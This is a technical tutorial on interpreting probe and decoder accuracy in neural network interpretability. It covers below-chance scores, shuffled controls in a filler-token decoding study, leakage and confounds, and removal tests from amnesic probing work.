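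Accuracy may also fall below chance because a researcher tried to remove a confound, for example by subtracting the effect of sentence length from all the activations before cross-validation. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports that this kind of correction can bias accuracy below chance, and that the bias disappears when the researcher fits the correction separately within each split.

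A score can also fall below chance because a probe gets groups of related items right or wrong together. He and colleagues report that a probe on the untrained Pythia 6.9B identified the number of a sentence's subject with 43% accuracy on 2,000 balanced prompts, and that their stored runs don't record why. If the 2,000 items were independent, that would be more than six standard deviations below chance. But the subjects came from only 30 nouns, each in singular and plural form, and the probe's training data included none of the test nouns. An untrained network wouldn't be expected to represent "judges" and "authors" alike, so the probe may have been consistently right or wrong about each word form. If so, and if the 60 forms were equally common, the standard deviation would be about 6.5 percentage points, and 43% would be only about one standard deviation below chance.

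## What a small rate above chance means

A control can get a few answers right even after the researcher has removed the link that should make the decoder accurate, and she then has to explain the baseline. If accuracy in the real experiment is barely above its baseline, she has to explain that result.

### Why a control still scores hits

A researcher whose shuffled-token control stays above zero can check for five causes in this order:

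1. The donor and the recipient share a target, so a judge that reads the donor's list correctly is also right about the recipient. She can count these pairs before running the judge.
2. The judge guesses, and common answers are sometimes right. For each answer, she can multiply how often the judge gives it by how often it is the target, then add up the products.
3. The scoring rule accepts wrong answers. She can read the hits or rescore them with exact matching.
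4. All the lists contain information that narrows down the answer. She can compare the control with a judge that sees only a generic list.
5. The hits are sampling noise. She can repeat the shuffle and calculate an interval.

Sampling noise is the last explanation to consider because it can account for any small count. A researcher who considers it first may look no further and miss a cause that would produce the same rate in a much larger experiment.

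The filler-token study shows how loose matching and shared information can arise. Brauer and colleagues scored element and city names without a judge by checking whether decoded tokens overlapped with the target's English or Chinese name. A token in Latin letters needed only four characters to count, so "City" would match Carson City, Jefferson City and Salt Lake City. By this measure, 66.9% of DeepSeek V3's lists had a match among their top two word tokens, but the published shuffled rates for these questions cover only the judges' scoring.

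Shared information could come from the five solved examples, which were the same for every question in a task. One of them used Kierkegaard's age at death, 42. If 42 appeared in every list, a judge that named it would be right whenever the target was the atomic number of molybdenum, which is also 42, whichever list the judge received. Subtracting each token's average score should remove most such tokens.

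### One hit in 236

DeepSeek V3 answered 236 of the 285 element questions correctly, up to three for each of the 95 elements. If each of these 236 questions was equally likely to receive the list from any of the other 235, the chance that the list came from a question about the same element depends on how the 49 wrong answers were spread across the elements.

If they fell on 49 different elements, 46 elements kept three questions and 49 kept two. Three questions about an element make six ordered pairs of recipient and donor, and two questions make two, so the number of matching pairs is

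46 × 6 + 49 × 2 = 374

out of 236 × 235 = 55,460, or 0.67%. If the wrong answers were concentrated on as few elements as possible, 78 elements kept three questions and one kept two. There were then 470 matching pairs, or 0.85%. A single shuffle would therefore give between 1.6 and 2.0 questions a list about their own element, on average.

Sonnet's first guess was right for 86.4% of questions when they were paired with their own lists, so these donors alone should produce about 1.5 hits. The control scored one hit, and a random shuffle would score one or fewer about half the time. These donors are therefore enough to explain why the control scored above zero.

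This calculation assumes that a question could receive a list about its own element. Brauer and colleagues mention no rule against this, and their released code should show whether there was one.

The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of hits for Sonnet on shuffled lists.

| Questions | Expected donors with the same target | Hits, first guess | Hits, five guesses | Hits, five guesses, prompt names the type of answer |
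|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements, DeepSeek V3 (236) | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Elements, Kimi K2 (237) | 1.6 to 2.0 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Capitals, DeepSeek V3 (218) | near 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Capitals, Kimi K2 (261) | near 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Shared targets can't explain 13 hits, but Sonnet could have reached about that number by guessing. If it named the donor's element and four others for each list, the four extra guesses would add about ten hits, for a total of about 12.

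The capitals are a useful contrast because the researchers asked only for the last letter, so each country or state appears once. Two questions can still share an answer, since Chandigarh is the capital of both Haryana and Punjab, and Victoria of both Seychelles and British Columbia. But even if DeepSeek V3 answered all four correctly, they would add only about 0.02 expected matches per shuffle, so its one hit in 218 probably has another cause, such as a lucky guess. The exact 95% interval for that rate is about 0.01% to 2.5%, so the count alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the rate for elements.

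The shared-target rate for one-fact addition is harder to work out from the published counts and has to be computed from the question list. The ten-dot condition had 500 questions but at most 314 different facts, so some facts must have appeared more than once with different numbers to add. Different facts can also have the same value, as when two people died at the same age.

### Rerunning the control without shared targets

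The researcher can rescore the judge's saved answers, which Brauer and colleagues released for the questions that the models got right. For the elements, she would score all 55,460 mismatched pairs and calculate separate hit rates for pairs that share an element and pairs that don't. The rate for pairs that share an element should be close to 86%. If the other rate is close to zero, shared targets explain the control's hit rate. Otherwise, she should read the remaining hits and continue down the list of causes. A rate of 0.4% over all these pairs would give her about 220 hits to read instead of one.

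If the prompt includes anything else about the question, she has to run the judge again with new donors:

1. Put the elements in random order and keep the questions about each element together.
2. Shift the token lists by three places, moving those at the end to the start.
3. Run the judge and score its answers against the recipients' targets.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the results.

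No element has more than three questions, so a shift of three places always moves a list to a different element. In other tasks, the shift should equal the largest number of items that share a target. The resulting rate helps diagnose the original control but doesn't replace it as the chance level.

### Whether to subtract the control rate

Subtracting the shuffled rate from the real one shows how many more correct answers per hundred the judge gives when each list is paired with its own example. Brauer and colleagues report this difference, which is 86.0 points for DeepSeek V3's element names. It is a fair summary if both rates come from the same examples and the control changes nothing else that helps the judge. It is also convenient for comparing prompts or layers whose controls differ.

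The researcher shouldn't subtract hits that come from shared targets, because a judge given a list about tungsten is correct to answer "tungsten". When some of a decoder's correct answers are guesses, subtraction also understates how often the decoder finds the answer without guessing. The chance-corrected score accounts for this only if guesses succeed at the baseline rate.

Subtracting the control's accuracy overstates how much the right input helps if the control misleads the decoder. Suppose a judge scores 65% with each example's own list, 45% with a donor's list and 60% with no list. The difference between the first two is 20 points, but 15 of those arise because the wrong list lowers the judge's accuracy. The right list raises accuracy by only 5 points over no list. The researcher should then report all three rates.

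Reporting the real and control rates separately, with their counts, is safest even when subtraction is valid. Readers can see from "204 of 236, against 1 of 236" that the control rate depends on a single answer, which they cannot see from "86.0 points".

### An accuracy of 53%

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones, tests it on 5,000 true and 5,000 false statements, and gets 53% accuracy. If the statements are independent, this is six standard errors above 50%, so luck is an implausible explanation, though several other explanations are plausible.

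Leakage is the first explanation to rule out. If 600 of the 10,000 test statements have copies in the training set and the probe has memorised them, it gets those 600 right and half of the other 9,400, for a total of 5,300, or 53%. Even a reworded copy may be close enough to cause this. To check, the researcher can put all versions of a statement on the same side of the train-test split and retrain the probe. If leakage caused the excess, accuracy falls to about 50%.

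A confound could produce the same excess, for example if the true statements were slightly shorter. To test this, she can train a predictor on length alone and see whether it also reaches 53%. She can also match the true and false statements for length and repeat the experiment, which is a stronger test because the predictor may use length differently from the probe.

Ben-Ami and colleagues used this approach when probing whether a video model had seen enough to answer a question. They first took all the negative examples from before the relevant evidence appeared, and a predictor given only the time reached an AUROC of 0.950. Its AUROC fell to 0.527 when they took negative examples from both before and after the evidence. The activation probes still scored between 0.733 and 0.905 in seven models, so timing could explain little of their success.

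They also built a test in which information about the video alone can't help. Each set pairs two questions with two segments from one video, and each segment contains the evidence for only one of the questions. Every segment is then a positive example with one question and a negative example with the other, so a score that ignores the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe reached 0.727 on 1,208 such sets. This design is especially valuable when the excess over chance is small, because the researcher doesn't have to think of every property of the video that might matter.

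If neither leakage nor a confound explains the 53%, the signal may be strong in a few examples or weak in many. The probe might get 600 arithmetic statements right and guess on the rest, or it might have a slight advantage on every statement. The first case would mean the activations clearly separate true arithmetic statements from false ones, and accuracy averaged over all topics was the wrong summary.

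Sorting the test statements by the probe's confidence can distinguish these possibilities. If the signal is strong in 600 statements, the most confident 6% of answers should be almost all correct. If the signal is weak everywhere, only about 58% of those answers should be correct, assuming the probe's scores for true and false statements follow normal distributions slightly shifted from each other. The researcher can then look for what the confident statements have in common, but she should test any pattern she finds on new statements, because some subset will always look good by chance.

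She can also write 25 versions of each statement and take a majority vote of the probe's outputs. If the signal is weak for every statement and the errors on different versions are independent, voting raises accuracy from 53% to about 62%. If the probe works only on the arithmetic statements, accuracy stays at 53%, because the probe already classifies those correctly and voting leaves it at chance on the others.

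### Significant but unimportant

With enough data, any excess over chance becomes statistically significant. On a million independent yes-or-no items, an accuracy of 50.2% is four standard errors above chance. A probe would reach about 50.2% if it had memorised copies of 0.4% of the test items and guessed on the rest. The p-value shows that something raised the accuracy above 50%, but not whether the cause is interesting or the effect is large enough to matter.

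A researcher can decide beforehand how far above chance the accuracy must be to support her claim. Suppose a probe needs at least 55% accuracy to be useful as a monitor. If it gets 5,300 of 10,000 answers right, the 95% interval runs from 52.0% to 54.0%, so its accuracy is clearly above chance but clearly too low for her purpose. With 100 items, an accuracy of 53% would not have shown whether the probe was better than chance or whether it reached 55%.

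A small rate can also be important if the baseline is much smaller. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored entries for the filler tokens between pairs of equation questions that shared their arithmetic but had different hidden values. This changed DeepSeek V3's answer in 34.7% of runs, usually to something that matched neither question, and produced the other question's answer in only 6.4%. However, that answer's rank among candidates for the next token rose from 236th to 15th. The 6.4% is therefore good evidence that the filler positions influence the answer, although it would be a poor success rate for controlling the model.

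### Decodable but unused

How far decoding accuracy exceeds chance doesn't show whether the model uses the decoded value. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on a task where the value couldn't help. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One experiment used only the 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, a model couldn't use it to choose an answer.

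They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, where always giving one answer scores 50%. For one type of recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8% on the model trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The probes' training and test sets used different verbs, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising words.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network on all the ordinary pairs, the probe scored 82.5% with pretrained vectors and 61.4% with random ones. But they found that even models that learned their vectors from scratch encoded properties the task didn't require.

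The researchers identified tense with rules that agreed with the probing benchmark's labels 89.4% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data. Still, it seems unlikely that a few mislabelled sentences could have made tense as easy to decode as it was after ordinary training.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how removing a decodable property affected BERT's word predictions. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations and, as a control, from activations with the same number of random directions removed. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%.

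| Property | Most common label | Probe | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the information it decoded. The probe for the start of a phrase beat its baseline by 26 points, yet removing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy. The probe for named entities beat its baseline by only 7 points, but removing that information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for removing random directions. Ranking these two properties by how far their probes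 beat the baseline would have put them in the wrong order of importance.

Part of the contrast comes from the scale, since named entities had only 14 points available above the baseline and the probe gained more than half of them. The result for phrases also applies only to the last layer, where BERT may have already finished using that information. The comparison with random directions matters most for grammatical relations. Removing the information about those relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions did almost as much damage.

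### Removing enough of the value

Many studies use a simpler test that removes only the direction a probe found. Jiang argues that this test can't show whether a model needs a value, because it leaves the value in the activations. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy. In one network, for example, accuracy on the parity task was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

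This can happen whenever the activations hold a value more than once. Suppose two coordinates both store y, and the probe reads the first. Removing the first coordinate disables that probe, but a new probe can read the second. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate and stays the same if it reads the second. The model may need y in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether it does.

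Jiang therefore used the repeated removal from *Amnesic Probing* and compared it with removing random subspaces of the same size. On the parity and S₃ tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when one direction was removed, which would normally suggest that they didn't use the value. They lost 78% to 98% after repeated removal in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, but at most 3.9% after random subspaces were removed. Removing one direction had left in place most of the decodable information that seemed unused.

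In one training run of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, removing 23 directions lowered a new linear probe's accuracy on parity to 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear encoding of parity that linear probes couldn't detect, or obtained parity from elsewhere.

In the larger pretrained models, only 4 of Jiang's 16 runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions, so the measured damage is a lower bound. On the bracket task, removing 100 of a small network's 128 directions was harmful even when they were random, so Jiang compared the networks after removing 32 instead. The transformer then lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% when the directions removed were random.

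If a probe scores 53%, a removal test would give very little evidence about whether the model uses the value. The researcher could remove a few directions to bring a new probe down to 50%, but if the model still worked normally, she would know only that it didn't need the small part of the value that a linear probe could read.
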